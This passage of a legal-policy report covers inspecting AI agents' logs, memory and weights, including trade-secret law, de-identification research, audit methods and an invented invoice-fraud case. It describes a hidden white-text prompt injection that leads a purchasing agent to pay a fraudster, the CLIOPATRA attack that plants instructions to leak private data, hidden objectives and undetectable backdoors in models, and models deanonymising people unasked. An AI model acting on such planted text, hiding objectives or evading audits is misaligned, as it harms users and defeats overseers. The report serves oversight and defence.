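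This arrangement protects secrets well but can weaken a defence, because the outside experts can't ask the developer's engineers about a log entry that only those engineers would understand. The outsiders have one week to request a version that the client can see, or to ask the Commission to admit more outside advisers. In court disputes about stolen trade secrets, however, the Trade Secrets Directive requires the group that sees the evidence to include at least one person from each party as well as its lawyers. English judges use similar groups, called confidentiality clubs, and are also reluctant to keep a party from seeing important evidence against it.

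Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission can require a company that claims secrecy to substantiate its claim for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

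These two articles apply only when the Commission opens proceedings to fine the developer of a general-purpose model. But any inspector can use the same approach and ask for reasons passage by passage.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

American federal courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, so a judge can order a party to produce one under a protective order. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secret without authority commits a crime. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets from people who request public records.

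Companies can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected to the agency disclosing the data or using it to assess competitors' products.

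Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark data as secret and guaranteed its confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. A company that registered a pesticide knew those terms in advance and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell it. Even where there was a taking, the usual remedy was compensation, not an order stopping the disclosure.

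A confidential inspection is hard to call a taking under *Monsanto*, because the developer keeps its secret. The takings argument is stronger if an agency promises confidentiality and then publishes what it received, or if a new law requires publication of secrets that companies developed before anyone expected such a rule. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

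### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems offered to the state's residents. The law lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

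On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or cleaned in a distinctive way (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

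xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

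In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) considers xAI's claim weak because a developer can disclose in a summary that it filters its data without revealing how. To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether the company, when it invested in the information, could reasonably have expected to keep it secret. xAI's best argument concerns that expectation, because the law covers systems released as far back as 2022.

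Even a complete victory for xAI would do little to help a developer resist a confidential inspection, because AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information publicly, where competitors can see it. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the law's purposes. If xAI won on that ground, the ruling would support confidential inspections as the less harmful alternative.

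### *State v. Pickett*

After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017, prosecutors relied on a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett's DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. Their expert, Mark Perlin, had co-founded the company that sells the program. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code to check whether it worked as Perlin described.

According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), the company offered an inspection in which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes and could not run the code. An expert can learn something by reading code, but without running it he would struggle to tell whether a suspected error changes the results.

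In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that Pickett was entitled to the source code under a protective order. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," they wrote. A defendant must first show a particular need for access. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific it is; how a court could protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant factors. The right of access also covers bug reports, change logs and records of testing and design.

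Earlier reviews of secret code influenced the judges. Reviewers had found that a DNA program New York City used in thousands of prosecutions was unreliable, and the city had to abandon it. Analysts also found errors in the code of TrueAllele's competitor STRmix and of a breathalyser. The judges listed penalties for violating the protective order, including criminal contempt and suspension of a licence, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled to source code*.

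In 2015, a California court reached the opposite result about the same program in *Chubbs*, accepting that published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough. New Jersey's approach is better, because code can implement a sound method incorrectly, and Perlin had written six of the seven studies meant to validate the program.

If prosecutors used an AI agent to pick a suspect out of thousands of hours of video, the suspect's lawyers could cite *Pickett* to ask for the agent's scaffolding and change logs, and perhaps for supervised access to its weights. The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts and concerns a murder charge. A client suing over a missed meeting has much less at stake and would find such a request harder to justify.

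### The test applied to weights

A leading developer's unpublished weights easily qualify as a trade secret, because the developer spends heavily to produce them and guards them closely. Published weights are not secret, but if an employer retrains an open-weight model on its own data, the retrained weights can be.

Some powers do override this secrecy, including the AI Office's power to evaluate models. Developers have their best case on the third question. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to remove its refusals. If the model is good at hacking, a leak could harm other people as well as the developer. A judge can punish whoever leaked the weights but can't retrieve the copies.

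Model weights shared with approved outsiders have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A protective order might have deterred an honest lawyer from leaking the weights, but it would not deter a foreign spy who broke into the lawyer's computer.

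The risk that the weights will leak is a strong argument against sending an inspector a copy, but a weaker one against letting her examine them, because she can usually do so on the developer's own servers. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had distributed them to many outsiders, which an inspection doesn't require. Nor is the risk of leaked weights a reason for the developer to withhold a log or a change record.

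### A system prompt

System prompts vary much more than weights in commercial value, and an instruction like "Never book first class" has none. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the incident in May 2025. That doesn't prove a business could safely publish a prompt containing the largest discount its sales agent may offer. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a competitor that it accused of tricking its system into revealing the prompt.

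Suppose the travel agent's prompt includes the highest rate it may accept from each hotel. A regulator could read those rates without harming the employer, but a hotel chain suing the employer could use them in its next negotiation. The judge could let the chain's outside lawyers read the whole prompt while the chain itself gets a version without the rates. If the dispute is about a wrong date, the employer could redact the rates for everyone and leave in the instructions on reading emails.

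### A memory file

A memory file often mixes secrets with trivia. One might record that an employee likes early trains, that a client will accept a 12% price rise in exchange for faster delivery, and that the same client is about to close a factory. The train preference is personal data but hardly a trade secret. The pricing information is probably the employer's secret. The factory closure is the client's secret, and the employer may have promised to keep it confidential.

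Whether the file is still secret depends partly on who could open it. Vinti and Choy warn that companies may jeopardise the protection of an AI tool's output if they store it where staff outside the "need-to-know" circle can see it, and that they must now also control what their agents can retrieve and pass on. If every employee's agent can read the file about the price rise, the employer will find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The same is true if the employer used a free service whose terms let the provider disclose what users type.

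In the Lyon dispute, the opposing party is the client, the one reader who must not see the note about the price rise. The employer can redact that note if it is irrelevant to the booking. If it is relevant, the client's outside lawyers can read it. Neither secret justifies withholding the note about early trains from the employee.

### Secrecy claims that end lawsuits

Critics think courts accept secrecy claims too easily. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe cases in which a claimant can't justify her request for evidence without evidence that only the other side has. Sound claims can then settle or fail before a judge considers them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge use a risk score at sentencing, although the defendant could check only the score and the information that went into it,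 not the program's secret method of calculating it.

The evidence is a set of individual cases, so it can't show how often secrecy defeats a good claim. Such defeats are hard to count because claimants who never get the evidence they need rarely reach a judgment. A judge can reduce the risk that secrecy defeats a good claim by privately reading the disputed material before deciding whether the claimant's request is justified.

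Cen and colleagues also point out that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release its code might allow supervised tests or hand over its internal results. Under their proposal, a court would deny a request if the claimant can already prove her case, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. The client in the Lyon dispute can prove the wrong date from the log, so a demand for the weights would fail this test. Otherwise, the court would compare the request's benefit with its risk, both measured in money. That works for a price list, but nobody can reliably estimate the cost of leaking a dangerous model.

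### Recognising an overbroad claim

The clearest sign of an overbroad claim is that the company never says what the secret is. A general statement that AI is a competitive industry did not satisfy Judge Bernal. A company should be able to describe a secret without revealing it, for example as "maximum hotel rates, lines 40 to 46".

Overbroad trade-secret claims often cover whole files. If only six lines of a 900-line log contain prices and the employer redacts the whole log, it is probably hiding something else or saving itself work. The inspector should ask for a list stating what each redaction covers, who owns the claimed secret, and what harm would result from disclosing it to her.

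She should also check what is already public. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their training-data summaries without apparent difficulty, which leaves xAI to explain why its position is different. This evidence is limited because a company can have a secret its rivals lack, and the directive also protects an unusual combination of facts that are individually public.

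Some information is embarrassing but not a trade secret. A log showing that an agent ignored its spending limit 300 times could drive customers away. But they would leave because of the fault, and a competitor could hardly use the log to build a better product.

A developer worried about theft should welcome an inspection on its own servers by an expert with no ties to its rivals. If it rejects that and every alternative, or offers only terms that make inspection impossible, theft is probably not its main concern.

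Inspectors cause some of these disputes by asking for "all code and data", which makes a broad objection reasonable. If an inspector asks only for the agent's tool calls on the afternoon of the booking, the company can't object that its weights are valuable.

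## Carrying out the inspection

An inspector who needs only one afternoon's tool calls can read them in an hour, but many inspections are broader. A regulator might want to know how often an agent sold to thousands of customers books the wrong date, and the logs she would need are full of strangers' private information. How much of it she reads depends largely on which records she opens first.

### Opening logs and memory in stages

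The least intrusive approach has four stages, and the inspector moves to the next only if the last one leaves her question open.

1. **Counts and metadata.** She asks how many sessions there were, when they ran, which tools the agent called and which calls failed. She reads nobody's messages.
2. **Automated classification.** A program, usually a language model, reads the logs on the holder's servers and answers fixed questions about each one, such as whether the booked date matches the date in the email. She sees only the totals.
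3. **A de-identified sample.** She reads a random selection of logs in which the holder has masked names and other identifying details.
4. **Full records.** She opens an unmasked log only for a specific reason, for example because the program found a mismatch that the masked text doesn't explain.

Inspectors can sometimes find a fault from counts alone. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from fetching a customer's order history. A table of the agent's failed requests would show that fault without anyone reading a complaint.

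Counts can also identify people. If a report lists 70 of 100 conversations as showing low frustration and 29 as showing medium, the remaining one must have been high, even if the holder left that figure out. This matters little among millions of users, but in an office of 40 people everyone may know who it was.

Inspectors can examine memory files in the same stages, starting with a list of the files and the dates they changed. Masking is less effective here, because colleagues can still recognise an employee from a page of inferences about her, even without her name. It is usually better to go straight from the list to the versions the agent opened in the sessions under examination.

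Courts have not settled on this approach. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a weight-loss app case that OpenAI cited in its copyright dispute, a New York judge ordered a search for relevant chats and held that the plaintiffs didn't need to see the rest. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), a California court ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had itself offered the whole sample, so the court never had to decide whether users' privacy called for a narrower search.

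### What classification can miss

The best public test of the classification stage took place this year, when three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The study left out business customers, so it did not cover agents that companies had built on Claude.

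The wording of the questions caused most of the trouble. Nobody could read the conversations, so a bad question was hard to spot. Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. An inspector who asks "What did the agent do wrong?" should therefore allow "nothing" as an answer, or she will get a fault for every booking.

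She should also try her questions on logs she can read. The three groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's real traffic, which is less casual. Questions that work on invented bookings could likewise fail on real ones. The masked sample therefore provides both evidence and a check on the classifier, so it should include logs the classifier passed as well as those it flagged.

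Totals can also leak private facts. *Clio* (2024) describes the layers of protection in Anthropic's tool, which was formerly called Clio. These include having a model strip out personal details and hiding small groups. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks, without success, to identify a user from the categories that the three groups received.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an attacker might extract private details from the tool's summaries. The test ran a copy of the tool on real chats mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. If the tool hid groups smaller than 50, the attacker planted 49 chats resembling the target's, so that the group would appear only if the target's chat joined it. The planted chats also contained instructions to repeat private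 details in the summary. The attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it announces the dates of a study only afterwards and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College test did not cover an attacker who could plant chats. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a study that samples a huge volume of traffic, but weaker for an inspection of one employer's agent, because the staff may know which weeks the inspector will examine and anyone can plant text in the log by emailing the agent.

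Google's *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, without anyone reading a prompt. At the study's privacy setting, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by only about 4%. This protection is strong, though weaker for someone with many conversations in the data, and it prevents the method from showing what happened in a particular conversation.

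### How many logs to read

As an illustration, suppose the travel agent books the wrong date at an unknown rate *p*, and an inspector reads *n* randomly chosen logs. The chance that she finds no wrong date is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample, she sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*, which gives about 3/*n*.

If she finds no wrong dates in 300 logs, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean logs. Few people could read that many, so for rare faults she will depend on the classifier.

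The formula assumes that she recognises every error. If she misses one in five, she needs 37,500 logs instead of 30,000. If she finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. If the company chose the logs, the formula doesn't apply.

A random sample is suitable for estimating rates, such as how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, but it is a poor way to investigate a specific incident. If the employer's agent has made 30,000 bookings and the inspector reads 300 at random, there is a 1% chance that the Lyon booking is among them. To find out why the agent chose the wrong day for that client, she should ask for the full log of that session and the memory files opened during it, and should not inspect the other 29,999 bookings.

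### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 20 million chats contain 2 million identifying details, such as names and phone numbers. A masking filter that removes 99.9% of these details would leave about 2,000.

Real filters may do worse. OpenAI's free Privacy Filter found 98.08% of the personal details in a corrected version of a standard test. At that rate, it would miss 38,400 of the 2 million. OpenAI says the program is not an anonymisation tool.

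Reading fewer logs helps more than improving the filter. A random sample of 30,000 of those 20 million chats would contain, on average, only three of the 2,000 leftover details, or about 58 of the 38,400.

A filter can also remove the wrong things. Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and private dates. In the Lyon log it would probably mask the name of the client's colleague but leave the sentence about the hospital, since illness isn't one of the eight. It might also mask the date of the meeting, the one detail that shows whether the agent made a mistake. The holder would have to adjust the filter to the inspector's question and have someone check the result.

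### Working out who wrote a masked log

Even a perfect filter for names leaves other clues, such as a job, a project and a city, and AI models have become good at combining them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified people from pseudonymous profiles and interviews, work that would take a human investigator hours.

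Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well masking prevents identification. They had a model write 822 interviews based on real people's online descriptions of themselves, and removed the direct identifiers. The five most accurate model setups, all with web search, each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then used a standard program to mask any remaining names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one setup had identified the person. At least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of those interviews.

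Those figures overstate the danger for most people, because the subjects had left plenty of material online and the 143 interviews were ones a model had already solved. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and found 43 matches that survived their checks, or 3.4%. Nobody has a list of the true names, so some matches could be wrong. Even so, a 3.4% rate would identify many people in a large collection of logs.

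Wen and Li got better protection by replacing true details with plausible false ones. An inspector can hardly use that method, because it would falsify the evidence.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to simulate a provider that holds a user's earlier chats under a known identity and tries to match later, anonymous chats to that user. When they allowed false matches for 10% of the people the provider didn't know, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of coding-agent users and up to about 10% of WildChat users. The coding group had only about 30 people. Rewriting the text to disguise its style did little to prevent matches.

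An employer is in a similar position to that provider, since it already has years of its employees' emails. If it commissions an inspection of their logs, it could probably recognise some of the authors from masked extracts. The inspector's report to the employer should therefore give findings and avoid long quotations.

An AI model that inspectors use to read logs may also identify people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes did this during ordinary tasks. Telling the model not to name anyone isn't enough. In Wen and Li's tests, models that obeyed such an instruction had still found the person's name in 37% of cases. Cutting off the model's web access is safer, though three models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from memory alone.

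European law is becoming similarly cautious. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests for anonymous data: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person from it. The guidelines are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

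Nearly every long conversation is unique, so a masked log will usually fail the first test. The company must then examine whether someone could realistically identify the person, because failing the test doesn't by itself make the log personal data. The Board follows *EDPS v SRB*, so the answer depends on who holds the data. The relevant means of identifying people are the auditor's own if she is independent, and the company's if she merely follows its instructions. In the second case, the logs will usually remain personal data in her hands. The Board also says companies shouldn't call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

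### What the weights can and cannot show

Logs and memory show what an agent did. The weights help establish which version of the model ran, how it behaves when someone replays the task, and whether it has hidden behaviour that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

An inspector can replay the Lyon booking through a programming interface without seeing the weights. If she has the weights, she can also change the model's internal calculations to test what caused the error.

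Hidden behaviour is the strongest reason to ask for the weights. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The training data helped a great deal, so an inspector with only the weights may do less well.

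A clean result does not prove that nothing is hidden. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple models so that nobody can feasibly detect it, even with full access to the weights.

An inspector with complete access to the weights, but not to the logs and memory, could establish that the model sometimes misreads dates, but not that it misread the date in the client's email.

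### Five ways to inspect a model

| Method | What it protects | What it hides from the inspector | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The weights, which she never receives | Internal workings; whether the developer has substituted another model | Routine |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | The weights, which stay on its servers | Whatever the staff don't show her | Familiar for documents and interviews, rare for weights |
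| Locked review computer | Files, against copying | How the model behaves, if the computer can't run it | Standard for source code, unusual for weights |
| Auditor's code in sealed hardware | The weights from the auditor, and her tests from the developer | Everything except the agreed results | Early trials |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | The contents of the file | How the model behaves | Simple for files; early for proving what a live service runs |

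**Remote queries** are cheap and put the weights at little risk, but the inspector has to trust that she is querying the right model. In 2024 Stanford researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. These services weren't necessarily dishonest, since a service may compress a model to save money. Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights for comparison, but the inspector can send the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and see whether the answers differ.

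**Supervised work** lets the inspector run experiments on the weights and question the engineers who trained them. The developer's staff may learn what she is testing, so it helps if those who assist her form what Brundage and colleagues call a clean team, which has access to confidential information but takes no part in competitive decisions. She should choose the experiments herself, because prepared demonstrations show little.

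**A locked review computer** is the usual compromise when one company must show its source code to another in an American lawsuit. Under the model order of the federal court in northern California, the computer stands in a secured room without an internet connection. The visiting experts may not copy the code to any device, but they can request limited paper extracts. The code's owner may watch them to prevent unauthorised recording.

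The same room works well for inspecting an agent's scaffolding, system prompt and change logs. It works less well for weights, because an inspector can learn little from billions of numbers without running the model, and the largest models need many specialised processors to run. An inspector who could read the weights file but not run the model would be worse off than the DNA expert in *Pickett*, who could have read the code.

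She should also keep her own backup. In November 2024 the newspapers suing OpenAI said its engineers had erased search results from a machine OpenAI had provided for examining its training data. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

**Sealed hardware**, which keeps even the server's operator from seeing what a program is doing, can protect both sides at once. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

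1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The hardware proves which program it is running. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests.
3. The tests run inside, and only a total score comes out.
4. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the weights and the tests, and publishes it.
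5. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and sends a signed proof with each answer.

The prototype ran a small, 8-billion-parameter model about 100 times more slowly than an ordinary graphics processor and at nearly 22 times the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected newer processors with built-in sealing to cut the overhead to about five times.

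Evaluators have since used the technique on larger models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first test in which the makers of a benchmark evaluated a proprietary frontier-class model inside sealed hardware. Nobody could inspect all the code that ran, because separating out the developer's proprietary software would have taken too much engineering. AVERI, an auditing institute, knowingly accepted this limitation. An inspector in a dispute might not, because the unseen code could in principle recognise the test and change the answers.

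Everyone must also trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the server. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. That would make the score harder to fake, but a single compromised chip could then leak the weights.

Even without those problems, an auditor who receives only a score can't follow up a strange answer. Sealed hardware is therefore better for checking a specific claim than for finding out why something went wrong.

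A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can show that the weights an inspector examined are the ones the developer recorded on the day of the incident. But it doesn't prove that the developer's servers were running those weights. Proving that for a live service requires sealed hardware that checks the model as it loads and signs the result.

Some commercial services already do part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it has approved, in a form that outsiders can verify.

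Compression complicates the comparison because a compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the sealed hardware compresses the model itself and signs both hashes. This proves that the compressed file came from the original, but not that the two models behave alike. In their experiments, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though compression was not the only difference between the two runs.

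None of this can be done afterwards. If nobody recorded a signed proof of which version was running in March, an inspector who arrives in December has to rely on the developer's own record.

Remote queries to the right model version, together with the log, would almost certainly be enough for the Lyon booking. Supervised work on the developer's servers is the best way today to look for hidden behaviour in a frontier model, because the inspector can change her plan as she learns more. A sealed test could then confirm that the model she studied is the one customers use.

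### What to agree in writing first

Before anyone opens a file, the inspector and the holder should agree on:

- the question, the accounts and dates it covers, and who decides whether a result justifies moving to the next stage;
- who draws the sample and runs the filter, and how the inspector can check both;
- the exact versions of the model, system prompt and scaffolding, with their hashes and how she will verify them;
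- which tools she may use, including whether an AI model may read the logs, where it runs and whether it has web access;
- a ban on trying to identify people, and what she does if she recognises someone by accident;
- whether the holder may watch or record her tests;
- what happens if she finds privileged material, a different fault or evidence of a crime;
- who may review her report, on what grounds and by when. In its agreements with the three research groups, Anthropic limited its review to users' privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy;
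- when she must delete her copies, and who keeps the originals in case someone disputes her findings.

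## A worked case: a company's purchasing agent pays a false invoice

In this invented case, a Dutch wholesaler with 60 staff runs an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, checks invoices against orders and pays them. The wholesaler built the agent itself on an American provider's model. The wholesaler's server stores the agent's memory and a bare list of its tool calls. The full activity log, with everything the model read and wrote, exists only at the provider, which deletes it after 30 days. The model's weights also stay with the provider.

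### Day 0: the payment

On Thursday 5 November 2026 the agent opens an email from a packaging supplier with an invoice for €84,000. The order is real, but a fraudster who has got into the supplier's mailbox has changed the account number. The fraudster has also added a line in white text, invisible to people, stating that the finance department has confirmed the new account. The agent saves the new number in its memory file on the supplier and pays the invoice.

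Nobody notices for 18 days. The wholesaler keeps nightly backups for only 14 days, so by day 19 the oldest one dates from day 5 and already contains the false number. The memory file as it was before the payment survives only in the provider's log, because the agent opened the file during that session.

### Day 19: the wholesaler and its bank

On day 19 the supplier's bookkeeper phones to ask where the money is. The wholesaler has 11 days left to save the provider's log. It should first suspend the agent, which would otherwise send the supplier's next payment to the fraudster too, and copy its memory and the original email.

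The wholesaler may read the records of this payment on its own server, and under *Bărbulescu* this should be safe if it has warned its staff that it might do so. It doesn't need a court order for the provider's log either. The provider is its processor, so the wholesaler can instruct it to keep that session's log past day 30 and send a copy. If the provider replies that it has no way to export logs it keeps only to detect abuse, the wholesaler should insist on written confirmation that deletion has stopped, which leaves time to argue about the copy.

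The wholesaler's bank has its own record of the payment but no general right to inspect the agent's memory or log. It can ask for them when the wholesaler asks for a refund. EU law generally requires banks to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. The bank will probably argue that the wholesaler authorised this one, because the agent used access that the wholesaler had given it. A log showing that the fraudster tricked the agent would not necessarily defeat that argument.

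The bank's check of the payee's name may matter more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. A bank that skips the check must refund the payment if it goes to the wrong account as a result, though business customers can opt out of the check for batches of payments. The bank's record shows whether it sent a warning, and the agent's log shows whether the agent received one and paid anyway.

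The EU has agreed on stricter rules for payment fraud, set out in the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026). They will generally apply 21 months after the new regulation enters into force, according to Finologee, which sells software to banks. They therefore cannot apply to this payment.

### Days 20 to 30: the police and the data-protection authority

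The wholesaler reports the fraud on day 20. The police can read the agent's memory without any special power because the wholesaler, as the victim, can hand it over. They need a special power to read the log only if the provider has refused to cooperate with the wholesaler.

A Dutch prosecutor could in principle send a European Preservation Order to the provider's representative in another member state. The regulation's text, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, allows such an order for any crime. The order can also preserve the data while the prosecutor uses an older procedure, such as mutual legal assistance, to obtain them. A suspect's lawyer can also ask for an order. But the provider could object that storage isn't a defining part of its service.

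The prosecutor may also have no working channel for sending the order. *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (Houthoff, 2026), published in August by a Dutch law firm, reports that the common IT system was not running and that Dutch implementing legislation was not expected until early 2027. It concludes that authorities could not yet formally send production orders. *EU e-Evidence is live today. Here's what actually changed* (Goodman, 2026) disagrees, because Article 19(5) allows other secure channels when the system is unavailable. Goodman's employer offers such a channel and so has an interest in this reading, but Germany's federal police had also asked providers which alternative they preferred. Goodman's reading seems closer to the regulation, though a prosecutor with ten days left shouldn't depend on winning that argument. It would be safer to ask the American authorities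 for a freeze under section 2703(f), through the 24-hour contact network created by the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data-protection authority, has a smaller role in the case. The break-in at the supplier's mailbox is a personal data breach, and the supplier probably has to report it within the usual 72 hours. The wholesaler would have the same duty if the fraudster had got into its own mailbox, but paying the wrong account isn't in itself a personal data breach.

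To investigate the supplier's breach, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) could order the wholesaler to produce the email and the session's log, but it couldn't use that power merely to trace the €84,000. The AP's *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026) warns that AI is increasing the risks of phishing and data breaches, so the AP may well want to know how the email fooled the agent.

### Day 35: the insurer

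The wholesaler is insured against fraud and told the insurer about the loss on day 19. On day 35 the insurer's investigator asks for the agent's records. Dutch law requires a policyholder to provide, within a reasonable time, the information the insurer needs to decide whether it must pay. The investigator can't access the server herself, but if the wholesaler refuses her request, the insurer may pay less or nothing.

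Suppose the wholesaler wrote on its application that a person approves every payment above €10,000, and a settings file shows that someone raised the limit to €100,000 in September. The insurer can reasonably ask for that file, the log of the payment and the memory file on the supplier, but not for six months of correspondence with every supplier. The wholesaler should mask personal details unrelated to the claim.

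If the wholesaler had waited until day 31 to write to the provider, the insurer could argue that the loss of the log had harmed it and reduce the payment. An insurer that pays also takes over the wholesaler's claims against others, perhaps including one against the supplier for its poorly protected mailbox. It would then need the records to sue.

### Day 60: the supplier

The supplier still wants its €84,000. Under Dutch law, the wholesaler can treat the debt as paid only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the account's owner was entitled to the money. The log could help either side, because it records what the agent checked before it paid.

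The supplier's sales manager can use the GDPR to ask for what the memory contains about her, such as a note that she gives a 3% discount whenever the wholesaler mentions a competitor. The supplier can't, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. It can instead rely on Dutch evidence law, which gives much broader access to evidence than German law does.

Since January 2025, Article 194 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure has given a party to a legal relationship, such as a contract, a right to inspect specific data about it. Under the amending act, the *Wet vereenvoudiging en modernisering bewijsrecht* (Staatsblad, 2024), the party requesting inspection must have a sufficient interest and pay the costs. The holder of the data can refuse if it has professional privilege or another weighty reason. Law & More's *Dutch civil evidence rules* explains that the right used to cover only specific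 documents and now covers data, including emails.

The supplier can therefore ask for the log of the payment and the agent's memory file about the supplier, even before it sues. If that file includes a rival's prices, the wholesaler has a weighty reason to mask them. It can also require the supplier not to pass on what it receives in the proceedings, which provides some of the protection of an American protective order.

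If the supplier fears that the wholesaler will delete the records, it can have them seized:

1. It asks a judge for permission, describing the data precisely and explaining why they might disappear. The judge normally decides without hearing the wholesaler.
2. A bailiff takes the data, with an IT expert if necessary. The supplier normally can't be present and receives only a general description.
3. The supplier must sue by a date the judge sets, or the seizure lapses.
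4. It can read the data only if a court separately decides that it may.

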